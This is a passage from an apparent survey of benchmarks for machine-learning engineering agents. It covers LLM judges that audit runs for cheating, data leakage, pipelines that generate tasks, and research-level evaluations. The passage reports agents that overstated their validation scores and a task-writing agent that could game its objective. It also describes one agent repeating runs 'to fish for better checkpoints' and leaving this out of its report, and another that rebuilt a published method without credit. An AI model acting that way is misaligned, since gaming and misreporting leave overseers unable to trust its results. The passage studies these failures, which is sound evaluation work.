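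### Checking the judge

*Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes a better-tested judge, which reads the records of a whole run and checks for four kinds of cheating. The default judge was Claude Opus 4.6, and two of the agents it judged came from the same family of models. To check for favouritism, the researchers had judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each review the same 40 runs, and all 120 verdicts were "clean". They then gave the judges five runs known to involve cheating, and each judge caught all five.

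The second test is more informative, because judges that never flag a run will also agree with one another. But it has only five cases, and a judge that catches just 55% of cheating runs would still catch all five about one time in twenty.

The same model, Claude Opus 4.6, did much worse on the test in *Tampered ML* (2026). The paper took experiment designs from published papers and made a second version of each with a planted flaw, such as letting test data influence the training. Models had to pick the original from each pair. Claude Opus 4.6 was right about 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It picked the original in both orders for only 43% of pairs, so its answer often depended on which version came first. The strongest models tested, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, reached 78% to 79% on that stricter measure.

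A plausible explanation for the difference is that judges in the first study had a list of specific violations to look for and a detailed record to search, while those in the second had to recognise an unsound method from its description. Benchmark designers can therefore expect more from a judge that checks precise rules than from one asked whether the work is good. Neither result shows how well GPT-4o, a much older model, judged programs on TAM Bench. A fair test would have people judge a sample of the same programs.

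Some rules can be checked without a language model. A static analyser, which examines code without running it, can trace whether test data reaches a step that should see only training data. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (2022) describes such a tool. Static analysers also make mistakes. In *ML2B* (2025), static analysis flagged fewer than 10% of 2,520 programs written by language models for possible leakage. About half of the flags were false alarms, many of them in training functions that never used the prediction data. The other flags, on about 4% of the programs, were possible leaks.

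### Better scores from worse methods

The leakage these tools look for is a flaw in the agent's own method. It differs from test answers left in the benchmark's files. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026) also distinguishes it from an agent's access to winning solutions and from training contamination.

*Data Leakage in Notebooks* gives a short example program that uses random data, so no model should do better than guessing. The program uses all the rows to pick the columns most closely related to the labels before dividing the rows into training and test sets. With enough random columns, some will match the labels by chance, including the test labels. The program reports an accuracy of 0.76, but the true accuracy is about 0.5.

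Similar flaws seem common in agents' work. SnipVote's *Agentic data science solutions often contain methodological failures* (2026) summarises an October study of agents on 220 data science tasks. Most of the agents' solutions had at least one methodological failure, such as leakage or improper validation. Stronger models and more complex harnesses did not solve the problem, and solutions with leakage tended to have higher accuracy.

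If this is right, ranking agents by accuracy can reward worse methods. But SnipVote's summaries are AI-generated, and they omit the strength of the relationship and the exact share of flawed solutions. They also don't make clear whether the accuracy came from the agents' own validation or from separate test data, which matters a great deal for a benchmark such as MLE-bench.

Faulty validation inflates an agent's own estimate of its score but not the benchmark's score, because the agent can't access the hidden answers. In *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026), the data came in successive time periods, and neighbouring periods were almost identical. In 28 runs, agents validated their models on randomly chosen periods, so the training data included close copies of the validation data. In 26 of those runs, the agent claimed a score more than 0.2 above the one it earned.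 Such an estimate misleads both the agent and its user, and may lead the agent to choose the wrong submission.

Other leaks raise the hidden test score as well. *LeakBench* (2026) gives agents hospital records that include information nobody would have when making the prediction, such as how long the patient stayed. The test records have the same columns, so a model that uses them does well on hidden data but would be useless in a hospital. The pizza competition in MLE-bench has this type of leak.

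In *LeakBench*, the agents with the highest apparent scores were the ones that failed the audit. On data from 430,731 hospital admissions, the leaks raised the AUC by 0.07 and the area under the precision-recall curve, which rewards finding rare cases without many false alarms, by 0.38. The 0.07 gain is large compared with the difference between bronze and gold in MLE-bench's competition on cancer in tissue images, which is about 0.01. An automatic procedure that kept adding whichever column most improved the score also chose the forbidden columns, so a leak can get into a model without any intent to cheat.

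*LeakBench* also shows the problem with scoring compliance as the share of rules passed. Four locally run language models passed between 67% and 83% of the individual checks, but all four failed the most important one. On TAM Bench, a program that obeyed four formatting rules and broke one rule about forbidden data would have a pass rate of 80%. A benchmark could avoid this by marking some rules as essential and rejecting any submission that breaks one.

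Rejecting every program with a leak may be too strict, because leaks differ widely. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) compares five kinds, from rescaling columns with the test rows included to letting duplicates of test rows into the training data. It matches each run that has a leak with a leak-free run that uses the same data, split and type of model, so the difference between their scores shows how much the leak inflates the score. A benchmark could use such estimates to reject a program only when its leak adds a lot to the score.

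TAM Bench's constraint pass rate would miss most of these failures, because its rules come from the competition pages. Organisers have little reason to tell experienced entrants not to select columns using the test rows. Jia and colleagues could add a standard list of such rules to every task, but they would have to decide whether agents should see it. In the financial study, no agent overstated its score by more than 0.049 when the instructions specified a sound validation method. Agents would probably do better work with the list, but withholding it would show whether they already know the rules.

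## Agents that build new tasks

TAM Bench's web agent can collect only competitions that people have already designed. Several newer systems also use language models to write the tasks. *MLE-Smith* (Qiang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) turns ordinary datasets into Kaggle-style competitions. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes SandMLE, which generates small artificial datasets. The Kaggle-MLE Factory, part of *MLExpert*, prepares past competitions automatically. AutoBenchmark, from *Aligning Autoresearch*, has a research agent create a whole benchmark.

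| Pipeline | Starting material | Tasks kept | Checks | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-Smith | 300 Kaggle datasets | 606 | scripts, a model as reviewer, a trial run by an agent | evaluation, later training |
| Kaggle-MLE Factory | past Kaggle competitions | 154 | scripts and a validator agent, then people | training |
| SandMLE | 60 MLE-bench tasks | 912 | scripts | training |
| AutoBenchmark | general rules, sometimes with a brief and source documents | 10 per benchmark | scripts, solver agents, model judges | evaluation |

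A faulty task does less harm in training than in evaluation. One broken task among SandMLE's 912 training tasks mostly wastes computing time, although leaked answers could also teach a model to look for leaks. In a ten-task benchmark, a broken task can change the score by ten points.

### MLE-Smith: from dataset to competition

Kaggle hosts thousands of datasets that have never been part of a competition. They come without a prediction target, a hidden test set or a metric, and MLE-Smith supplies all three. It uses three agents, each running GPT-5:

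1. The Brainstormer explores the dataset and proposes up to three tasks. A dataset of job postings, for example, might support one task on predicting salaries and another on sorting jobs by industry. The labels must be in the data or follow exactly from it, so the agent may not invent them.
2. The Designer writes the task description, the program that splits the data, the grading program and a sample submission.
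3. The Refactor agent rewrites everything in a standard format.

Scripts then check that the files exist and the programs run. A language model reviews the task for missing information, leaked answers and metrics that reward shortcuts. Finally, an agent attempts the task in at most ten steps. The task passes if the agent gets a non-trivial score and better methods improve the score.

The agents wrote 807 tasks from the 300 datasets, and 606 tasks from 224 datasets remained at the end. Each task cost $0.78 on average and took about seven minutes to write. The trial run that followed usually lasted less than ten minutes.

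Nearly all the losses were of whole datasets, which suggests problems with the data or with running the pipeline on it, rather than a reviewer picking out weak tasks. The 300 datasets averaged 2.69 tasks each, and the 224 that remained still averaged 2.71. If the checks had rejected a quarter of the tasks one by one, most datasets would have lost a task and very few would have lost all of them. The scripts rejected little, since the Designer passed them on the first attempt more than 99% of the time.

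To measure the quality of the generated tasks, Qiang and colleagues ran eight models on 50 of them and on 50 human-designed tasks from their earlier collection, MLE-Dojo. The models' Elo ratings on the two sets had a correlation of 0.98, and the rankings matched except for the order within two pairs of neighbouring models. The models ranged widely in ability, from the weak GPT-4o mini to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which makes agreement easier, but the correlation is still 0.92 without the two weakest.

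The agreement is much worse for some types of task. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on both the text and the tabular tasks in MLE-Dojo, but sixth of eight on the generated ones. Only 17 of the generated tasks are text or tabular, so chance may explain part of the difference. But MLE-Smith produces these two types most often, and a benchmark made mainly of such tasks could rank models quite differently.

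Qiang and colleagues conclude that the ratings from the two sets are "statistically indistinguishable", which is too strong a conclusion to draw from eight models. They estimate that a model's rating can differ by up to about 96 points between the sets, which is more than the 77 points separating third place from sixth on MLE-Dojo.

New tasks also don't necessarily contain new data. The 50 generated tasks draw on well-known public collections, including CNN and Daily Mail news summaries and the LibriSpeech recordings. Even when MLE-Smith generates a task that no model has seen, the answers may have been online for years.

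Other developers have since used MLE-Smith for training. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes a collection of 5,758 training tasks, including 3,362 from MLE-Smith. The paper reports that tasks generated from datasets vary more in quality than those based on competitions, and it adds another filter. A language model rates each task's validity, data, complexity and use of the source files, and only tasks with its top verdict stay in the collection. *AI Scientist Via Synthetic Task Scaling* describes another pipeline that builds training tasks by picking research topics, finding real datasets to match and writing the code.

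### The Kaggle-MLE Factory: conversion with a human check

The Kaggle-MLE Factory starts with a list of 11,649 Kaggle competitions. A discovery agent looks for finished competitions with at least 50 teams, no more than 200 GB of data and a suitable submission format. It skips competitions already on a list of existing tasks. Other agents then work out what the data files contain, split the labelled data into a training set and a hidden test set, and write the grading program.

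A validator agent checks each finished task on the real data. It looks for degenerate labels, examples that appear in both the training and test sets, and a grading program that fails to return a valid score. Any errors go back to the agents that built the task.

The process produced 160 tasks that passed the automatic checks. Human reviewers then removed six of them, about one in 27, because of unresolved problems with labels or scoring. The true share of unusable tasks may be higher, because human reviewers also miss problems, as they did in MLE-bench.

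With a language model doing the final review, *Frontis-MA1*'s own conversion pipeline produced 2,240 tasks from Kaggle competitions. A fault rate of one in 27 would mean about 80 bad tasks, though its quality filter may catch some that the Factory's validator would miss.

The Factory's tasks helped train MLExpert, a 35-billion-parameter model. Training raised its any-medal rate on MLE-bench Lite from 37.9% to 72.7%. This suggests that the tasks are useful but does not measure their quality, because the training also used 134 tasks from MLE-Dojo, other tasks based on scientific papers, and records of general coding work. Training on the coding records alone raised the rate to 47.0%.

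### SandMLE: small datasets with hidden rules

Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it attempt tasks many times and strengthening the behaviour that scores well. This is slow for machine learning engineering because each attempt involves training other models. One run of an agent's code took 196 seconds on average on the MLE-bench tasks that Zhou and colleagues started from. It took 14 seconds on SandMLE's tasks, because each dataset has only 50 to 200 examples.

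The paper follows one task from start to finish. The original competition asks for the animals in photographs from wildlife cameras. An agent called the Data Strategist kept its structure, with many categories and a few much more common than the rest, and changed the subject to road damage. It also added motion blur, as if the photographs came from a moving car, and specified a hidden rule for the labels:

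label = *f*(features) + noise.

Here, the features include the image's contrast and the proportion of it made up of edges, and these determine the severity of the damage. The blur makes some minor damage look like intact road, and those images get the label "intact". A second agent wrote a program that drew 147 artificial images and labelled them by this rule. A third wrote the grading program, and a fourth wrote the description that the model sees during training.

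The second agent's program also trains several baseline models, from simple to sophisticated. Their scores become the thresholds for median, bronze, silver and gold. A script then checks that each threshold is better than the one before it, and that gold is better than the score of a file of random predictions.

Zhou and colleagues began with 1,200 task specifications. They removed 94 whose programs failed to run and another 194 whose thresholds were not in the intended order, which left 912. The second group made up about one in six of the tasks that ran.

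The check requires only the gold threshold to beat the random file. In the road-damage task, the thresholds are 0.68 for gold and 0.55 for silver. If the random file had scored 0.60, the task would still have passed, and an agent could have won silver by guessing. Requiring every threshold to beat the random file would prevent this.

To check that the tasks separate strong models from weak ones, Zhou and colleagues compared four models on 64 of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 92.9% of its comparisons, DeepSeek-V3 39.9%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 35.6% and GPT-4o mini 25.5%. The models ranked as expected, but only Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a win rate far from any other model's.

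The effect on real competitions is harder to judge. After training on SandMLE, one model won medals in five of the 22 MLE-bench Lite competitions, up from three. A second also won medals in five, up from four, and a third in six, up from three. The three models together gained only six medals. With the AIDE harness, the largest model won three medals both before and after training.

SandMLE would make a poor benchmark in its present form. With a hidden test set of 50 examples, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points. In training, such errors partly cancel out over many attempts, but they would make it very hard to compare two good agents on a single task. Finding a rule in 100 artificial images is also quite different from working with a large, messy dataset.

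### AutoBenchmark: a benchmark from a research agent

The other three pipelines build prediction tasks with a hidden test set. AutoBenchmark gives its agent much more freedom, including the choice of what to measure. *Aligning Autoresearch* reports on three benchmarks built with human direction. The task in Rebuttal Bench is to judge whether a scientist's reply to a reviewer resolves the criticism. The task in Graveyard Bench is to propose research ideas, with a penalty for those that earlier studies have ruled out. In SilentTrain Bench, which is the closest to machine learning engineering, an agent must fix bugs that make a model worse without causing an error message.

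The research agent builds each benchmark over ten rounds. In each round, it writes or revises ten tasks, each with a reference solution and grading criteria. The system runs the reference solutions and accepts the tasks only if they score at least 0.9 out of 1, which shows that the tasks can be solved as judged by the agent's own grading criteria. Two solver agents then attempt each task once. Finally, a language model judges whether the benchmark measures what it is supposed to and whether it is correct, feasible, useful and good overall. The next round starts from the hardest version so far that passed all five judgements.

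Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 writes the tasks, acts as one of the two solvers, grades the answers and judges the benchmark. It could therefore miss its own task-writing mistakes when it judges the benchmark.

### How a task writer can game its objective

AutoBenchmark's research agent succeeds when solvers get low scores. The simplest way to lower the scores is to make the tasks impossible, for example by leaving out a necessary file or writing a grading program that rejects correct answers. It is impossible to tell such a benchmark from one that is hard for good reasons by looking only at the solvers' scores.

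The agent could also exploit the weaknesses of particular solvers. It reads their answers and full records, so it might notice that one of them misunderstands a certain phrase and then use that phrase in every task. That solver's scores would fall even though the tasks required no more skill.

AutoBenchmark checks whether the research agent has tuned its tasks to the solvers inside the loop by also running outside solvers, whose results the agent never sees. One, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, attempts the tasks after every round, and another, Claude Opus 5, attempts only the final version. Suppose the inside solvers' scores fall from 90 to 40. If an outside solver's score also falls to about 40, the tasks have probably become harder in general. If it stays at 80, the agent has probably tuned them to the inside solvers.

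The results show no sign of such tuning. On the hardest version of Rebuttal Bench, the inside solvers scored 43.5 and 51.2, and Nemotron scored 39.1. However, Nemotron and the weaker inside solver, Muse Glimmer, both have about 30 billion parameters and may share weaknesses that larger models do not have. Claude Opus 5, a better test of that possibility, scored 65.9.

Outside solvers cannot detect a task that is broken for everyone, because a wrong answer key lowers every solver's score and the inside and outside results still agree. Running the reference solution might not help either, because the same agent writes both the solution and the answer key. If the agent makes the same mistake in both, the solution will earn full marks.

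The judges are meant to catch problems that don't show up in the scores. In one benchmark, they found notes that revealed the answers in files the solvers could read. In another case, the agent cited a chapter of a causal inference textbook but had saved the home page of a university department instead. The judges also rejected the fifth version of Rebuttal Bench as infeasible, although it had the lowest score so far. The agent went back to the third version and, in the eighth round, reached an even lower score with all five judgements positive.

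From the second round on, another judge checks whether an author who had never seen the solvers' answers would have had a reason to make each of the agent's changes to the tasks. For example, the agent may correct an ambiguous instruction, but it may not add a detail just because that detail confused a solver. The rule is sensible and other pipelines could copy it, though it still relies on a language model to judge motives from a text.

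MLE-Smith's agents finish their work when a task runs, satisfies the reviewer and gives the trial agent a non-trivial score. None of these checks favours hard or original tasks. They may even exclude some of the most useful ones, because a problem on which a ten-step GPT-5 agent makes no progress could help distinguish between stronger agents.

### What human direction changed

*Aligning Autoresearch* compares runs with different amounts of human help. In one run, the agent had only general rules and chose its own subject. In others, a person gave it either a one-sentence goal or a detailed specification with selected source documents. The table gives the two outside solvers' scores on the final version of each benchmark. Lower scores mean harder tasks.

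| Benchmark | Human direction | Nemotron | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own choice | none | 80.0 | 98.0 |
| Rebuttal Bench | one sentence | 81.0 | 83.1 |
| Rebuttal Bench | detailed | 39.1 | 65.9 |
| Graveyard Bench | one sentence | 75.4 | 90.7 |
| Graveyard Bench | detailed | 52.0 | 84.4 |

Without direction, the agent produced a benchmark that was nearly useless for testing Claude Opus 5. The first three versions were even worse. Muse Spark scored 100 on each, and none passed all the judgements. Giving the agent a one-sentence goal barely changed Nemotron's scores. Detailed direction lowered them by 42 points on Rebuttal Bench and 23 on Graveyard Bench, but Claude Opus 5 still did well on Graveyard Bench.

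The comparison with the undirected run is rough because that run produced a benchmark on a different subject. The comparison between brief and detailed direction is better, but a detailed specification always came with selected documents, so it is unclear which of them helped. Each benchmark also has only ten tasks.

A further experiment isolates the effect of human advice more cleanly. After five rounds on SilentTrain Bench, Muse Spark still scored above 92. The researchers then made two copies of the project and let the agent continue one without help. In the other, a person told the agent to give solvers a job lasting several hours, use complete files instead of excerpts, and test how the repaired program behaved instead of using a fixed checker.

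| Solver | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark (inside) | 88.1 | 64.2 |
| Muse Glimmer (inside) | 85.6 | 54.2 |
| Nemotron (outside) | 83.8 | 48.8 |

Both continuations had the same agent, subject, documents and history, so the advice is the most likely reason for the gap, though this is only one pair of runs. None of the advice changed what the benchmark measured, so the agent already had a reasonable aim and needed help turning it into hard tasks. The paper predicts that this need will change as models improve, and proposes rerunning AutoBenchmark to track it.

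### Scores without a human leaderboard

MLE-bench's saved leaderboards show that people could solve each problem, and how well they did. The Kaggle-MLE Factory converts past competitions, so it has this advantage too. During MLExpert's training, a valid submission earns a reward of about 1 for bronze or silver and 2 for gold, with thresholds specific to each competition. Nobody has competed on a newly written task, so the other pipelines need something else to compare an agent's score with.

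MLE-Smith compares eight models using Elo ratings, which can show that one model is better than another but don't measure how well either performs. If all eight did badly on a task, the ratings would look the same as if all eight had done well in the same order.

Qiang and colleagues also track how each model improves over ten steps. They put its scores on a scale from 0 to 1,

(score − model's lowest score) / (model's highest score − model's lowest score),

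with the sign reversed for error metrics, and then plot the best value so far. A model that improves its accuracy from 0.500 to 0.501 goes from 0 to 1, as does one that improves from 0.50 to 0.95. The curve can never fall, and it always ends at 1 if the model has at least one valid score. Qiang and colleagues present the rising curves as evidence that the tasks are learnable, but random scores would produce rising curves too.

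SandMLE uses its baseline programs as the reference. This is more informative because anyone can rerun a baseline and see what it takes to beat it. The threshold names are misleading, though, because gold in SandMLE means beating the strongest baseline an agent proposed, not a field of human competitors.

Artificial data could provide an even better reference. The designers know the rule that produced the labels and how much noise they added, so they could calculate the best score any solution could achieve on average. They could then score agents by how far they get from a simple baseline to that limit. Real competitions cannot be scored this way, because nobody knows what the limit is.

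AutoBenchmark grades answers by the agent's own criteria and uses the reference solution to prove that a high score is possible. A score of 60 means an answer earned 60% of the available credit. It does not show how a human expert would have done in the same time, or whether an expert would agree with the criteria.

The most direct replacement for a leaderboard is to have people attempt some of the new tasks, but this would cost far more than writing them. MLE-Smith's 606 tasks cost about $470 to write, at $0.78 each. If three engineers each attempted 20 of them and spent six hours per task, the work would take 360 hours and cost $36,000 at a hypothetical $100 an hour.

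## Whether a high score carries over to other machine learning work

A Kaggle competition gives entrants a clearly stated problem, a labelled dataset and a metric. Working engineers often have to produce all of these themselves. A hospital that wants to use machine learning on its scans must first decide which predictions would help its doctors. It must then collect and label the scans, and decide how many false alarms it would accept to catch one more tumour. An agent that wins medals has shown it can do the work that follows these steps, on the kinds of subject Kaggle covers.

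Since late 2025, several groups have tested agents on tasks that provide less of this help or come from more specialised fields. Most scores are low, but the tests differ in so many ways that the low scores may have different causes.

### Medical images

*ReX-MLE* (Kenia, Zhang and Rajpurkar, 2025) keeps the competition format but applies it to medical imaging. Its 20 tasks come from ten competitions on the website Grand Challenge. In one task, the agent receives labelled brain scans of stroke patients and a program that calculates the metric, and must mark the damaged area. In all but one task, the agent must save its predictions as separate files, such as three-dimensional images, which is harder than filling in a table.

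The December 2025 paper tested three harnesses running GPT-5, each with 24 hours per task on an H100, a much faster GPU than MLE-bench's standard A10. The average percentile was 12.2% for R&D-Agent, 9.1% for AIDE and 4.5% for ML-Master. Of the 60 attempts, 32 ranked in the 0th percentile and three more failed outright.

These percentiles are much harsher than MLE-bench's. Kenia and colleagues compared the agents with at most the ten best human entrants, so an agent that would have come 11th out of 200 scores 0%. The raw results show that many of the failures were real all the same. On the stroke task, the best of the three agents had a Dice score of 0.04, compared with 0.79 for the human reference. (The Dice score measures the overlap between the predicted and true areas, from 0 to 1.)

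Kenia and colleagues tested whether missing medical knowledge limits agents' scores by giving them the winners' reports from ten medical competitions in MLE-bench. These reports describe the winning method without the full code. If a failed run counts as the worst result, scores rose in nine of the 30 comparisons, fell in 16 and stayed the same in five. Many of these changes must be due to chance, but a large benefit would have been visible. The agents seem to have had trouble carrying out a good method even when given one. In the ReX-MLE runs, they typically used only 10% to 20% of the processor's memory and tried one experiment at a time.

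The figures from Kenia and colleagues cast doubt on their further conclusion that the choice of language model matters little. On the stroke task, ML-Master's Dice score was 0.00 with GPT-5, 0.46 with Gemini 3 Pro and 0.65 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Claude score ranked only in the 25th percentile, but it is much closer to the human score of 0.79 than to zero. All three models are now about a year old, so the published scores are poor evidence of how current agents would perform.

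### Published results in the natural sciences

*NatureBench* also differs in subject matter, with tasks in fields such as protein biology and molecular design. It compares agents with published research instead of human competitors. Agents have only four hours per task, but unlike in MLE-bench, they can check their score on the hidden test data throughout the run.

Claude Opus 4.7 matched the published result on 47.8% of all tasks, but its rate was 56.2% in protein biology and 21.4% in biomedical modelling. Other agents had difficulty with roughly the same fields. A model's overall rate therefore depends heavily on the mix of fields, a problem TAM Bench tries to address by balancing its tasks by data type.

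The researchers classified 900 runs from ten agents by how each run succeeded or failed. In 45.5% of the successes, the agent had turned the scientific problem into ordinary prediction from labelled examples. Only 17.3% of successes came from reasoning about the science or from using a method like the paper's. Of the failures, 45.1% came from choosing the wrong method, 24.4% from running out of time or computing power, and 3.1% from misunderstanding the task.

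Knowing which method to use was often not enough for an agent to match a published result, at least within four hours. While checking their tasks, the researchers gave agents the original paper and told them to follow its method. Claude Opus 4.6 came within 5% of the published result, or beat it, on 30 of the 90 tasks. Without the paper, it had fully matched the published result on 33. The two runs had different instructions, since an agent without the paper could use any method, but the result agrees with the experiment on winners' reports.

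Brilliantov and colleagues ran the same agents on both benchmarks, which tests more directly whether MLE-bench scores carry over. The table gives their results with the model Kimi K3, counting only the submission with the best hidden score from each run.

| Harness | Medals on 30 MLE-bench tasks | Published result surpassed on 40 NatureBench tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain session | 65.6% | 26.7% |
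| MLEvolve | 63.3% | 11.7% |
| AiScientist | 53.3% | 27.1% |

Surpassing published research is a higher standard than winning a bronze medal, so the drop from the first column to the second does not measure a loss of ability. The order of the harnesses is more informative. MLEvolve was 10 points ahead of AiScientist on MLE-bench but 15 points behind it on NatureBench. MLEvolve's model writes programs but cannot run commands or inspect files itself, which may matter more when the data is unfamiliar. Medal results could be a poor guide to choosing a harness for scientific work.

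### Inventing a method

An agent can do well in a competition by choosing known methods and tuning them to one dataset, but machine learning research aims for methods that also work elsewhere. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can find such methods, using 140 tasks in 12 areas of machine learning. Each task asks the agent to improve one part of an existing system, such as the rule that updates a neural network during training. The agent can edit only that part, and the benchmark limits the model's size in tasks where a larger model could help. The agent can also read the code of at least three strong human methods.

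The score shows how the agent's method compares with the human ones. For a metric with an upper limit, it is

((*x* − worst) / (limit − worst))^γ,

where *x* is the agent's result and "worst" is the result of the weakest human method. Lyu and colleagues choose γ so that the strongest human method scores 0.5. Suppose the weakest has an accuracy of 0.60, the strongest 0.80, and the limit is 1. The strongest is then halfway up the range, so γ is 1 and an agent with an accuracy of 0.90 scores 0.75.

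Every method has to work in at least three settings, such as different datasets or model sizes, and the task score is the geometric mean of the results. A method that scores 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1 gets

(0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.33,

while the ordinary average would be 0.43. An agent therefore gains little from a trick that works on only some of the data.

In May 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 36.0 out of 100, compared with 42.6 for the best human methods. The human average is below 50 because different methods win on different metrics and settings. But agents reached the human level in some areas. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 50.1 on optimisation and theory, where the human methods scored 41.3.

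The limit of three test runs per task might explain the gap. But when Lyu and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro many more attempts, its scores on simpler tasks improved but soon levelled off, and its scores on a complex deep learning task stayed below those of the best human method. Two forms of automated search kept or raised scores in the visible settings but did worse in a hidden one. Web access and background reading brought only modest gains.

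Lyu and colleagues also let five agents plan their own experiments in language model training. An agent could divide the computing time of two full training runs among up to 20 smaller tests, as a human researcher with a limited budget might. Only GPT-5.4 did better than with fixed full-size runs. The other four did worse, because they had more ways to choose uninformative experiments.

The most generous test of invention is InnovationEval, from the research group Epoch AI. It gave two agents 3,000 GPU-hours each to find a new way of improving a language model after its main training. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes early results, comparing the agents' work with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method developed by people in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither agent's model had seen the paper on that method, and neither agent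 had internet access.

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, mostly by borrowing from earlier methods it had access to. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real gain. Both agents repeated almost identical training runs, which can make a useless method look better by luck. Fable 5 wrote that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", while Sol's report did not mention the repeats. Hidden test data guards against most of this kind of inflation on MLE-bench, but in research a person has to find it by checking the work.

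### Without a metric or a set way to answer

Unlike InnovationEval, which specified what to improve, FrontierML requires agents to devise their own metrics and decide how far to trust them. The startup Synthetic Sciences released the benchmark on November 19, 2026. According to Radar Digital's *FrontierML*, each of the benchmark's 25 challenges gives an agent an open research problem, 12 hours, H100 processors and access to scientific papers and datasets. One challenge is to train language models without backpropagation, the standard way of working out how each part of a neural network should change. Synthetic Sciences evaluates the finished model or method by criteria the agent could not access directly.

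None of the five models tested reached the benchmark's high-performance level on any challenge. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest average score, 0.523, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Radar Digital does not explain what 0.523 means on the benchmark's scale or say how a skilled person would score. The agents have room to improve by Synthetic Sciences' standard, but the result does not show how far they are behind human researchers.

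*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) uses no automatic score. In its "shadow evaluation," an agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade the result. The agent's model cannot have learned the answer from the paper, and the graders know the problem well. In July 2026, the researchers reported results for two such questions. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing time. They completed all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question.

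Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents would fail. An agent that could answer half of all such questions would still fail on both about a quarter of the time. The graders might also favour an approach close to their own. But the result is still useful, because the agents finished the engineering without answering the questions, and a benchmark that scores only the engineering would have missed that. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post about the study, lists creativity and judgement among the missing abilities and says the researchers plan to repeat these evaluations regularly.

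### Unfamiliar subjects, missing skills or old models

Low scores on these tests could come from an unfamiliar subject, from a skill that competitions do not require, or from old models and tight budgets. Each test combines them differently:

| Test | Subject | What it requires beyond a typical competition | Agents and budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX-MLE | medical images | large, specialised files | 2025 models, 24 hours |
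| NatureBench | natural sciences | matching published research | models up to mid-2026, 4 hours |
| MLS-Bench | machine learning | inventing a method that works in several settings | early 2026 models, 3 test runs |
| InnovationEval | machine learning | inventing a training method | mid-2026 models, 3,000 GPU-hours |
| FrontierML | machine learning | choosing how to measure progress | late 2026 models, 12 hours |
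| Shadow evaluations | machine learning | deciding how to answer an open question | mid-2026 agents, 6 days |

Agents' unfamiliarity with the subject probably explains part of the results on ReX-MLE and NatureBench, where scores differ widely between types of task. It cannot explain the results on the other four, which are about machine learning itself. Even in medicine and biology, the experiments with winners' reports and original papers suggest that agents had trouble with the engineering as well as the subject.

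Old models are a likely cause of the worst ReX-MLE scores, given how much the stroke results changed with the model. They may also account for some of the gap on MLS-Bench. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, a LessWrong post, compares how fast models can get an image classifier to train, which can be measured exactly. It reports that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly shortened the training schedule of an existing solution, while the newer Fable introduced new ideas. The MLS-Bench results come from models older than all three.

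Later scores on MLS-Bench will need careful interpretation. *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) trains models to judge research ideas before an agent spends time testing them, and evaluates the system on the benchmark's 30-task Lite version. Some of those tasks also supplied training data, so a good result on them would be weaker evidence that the system can invent methods for problems it has not seen in training.

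The evidence for a missing skill is strongest in InnovationEval, because the agents used recent models and had a large budget to work on a familiar subject. However, InnovationEval covers only one discovery, and coming up with the idea was only part of the difficulty. Fable 5 still did not reach the original paper's score when Owen and Bye gave it the paper's text. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training also fell short. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly rebuilding the published method without crediting it.

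A quick, exact measure seems to make it much easier for agents to invent new methods. In the speedrun, an agent can soon tell whether an idea works. The company Prime Intellect ran agents on a similar race to train a small language model in fewer steps, and also told them that a better method existed. Researchers rarely know this, and their experiments can take days and give noisy results. Claude Opus 5.5 did at least as well as the human-built references on *Singularity-Bench*, but that benchmark also supplies a goal and a way to measure it. Current agents can therefore do much more than win competitions, but the best evidence for this comes from tasks where someone else has defined success.

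### What more tasks can and cannot measure

Adding tasks from more fields is a good way to address the problem of unfamiliar subjects, provided each field has enough tasks to measure performance in it. NatureBench has five tasks in relational reasoning, and the typical agent matched the published result on three. With so few tasks, a 95% confidence interval for its true rate of matching published results runs from about 15% to 95%.

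Broad coverage also takes a lot of computing time when the tasks resemble real model development. The OpenRSI Index, a benchmark previewed in September 2026, aims to cover every stage of building large AI models. A single run of its sample pre-training task takes 18,432 H100 processor-hours, about 26 times as many as running every task in MLS-Bench. Fixed programs still score the agents against a human recipe, so the organisers have already chosen what to optimise.

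More tasks of this kind cannot show whether an agent would choose a sensible metric. FrontierML comes closer by hiding its criteria, but the organisers still choose them, so an agent that found a better way to measure progress could score lower for using it. A hidden score can test whether an agent's metric tracked the organisers' goal, but judging whether that goal was worth pursuing takes an expert who can disagree with the organisers.

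Shadow evaluations use such experts, but they are hard to repeat in large numbers. Each needs an unpublished paper and authors willing to take part, and the question loses much of its value once models have trained on the published answer. This happened to InnovationEval within months, before Epoch AI had finished its write-up. It would take 14 failures and no successes to show with 95% confidence that agents' success rate was below 20%, and Kirgis and colleagues have only two failures.

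None of the six tests lets an agent choose its own problem, since even the shadow evaluations start from a human researcher's question. An agent could therefore have a perfect medal rate and still be poor at deciding what to work on. The closest evidence on this ability is the single undirected run in *Aligning Autoresearch*, which produced a very easy benchmark. But the same agent also had trouble making tasks hard when people chose the subject, so the result may not reflect a poor choice of problem.

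## Keeping scores comparable when the tasks change

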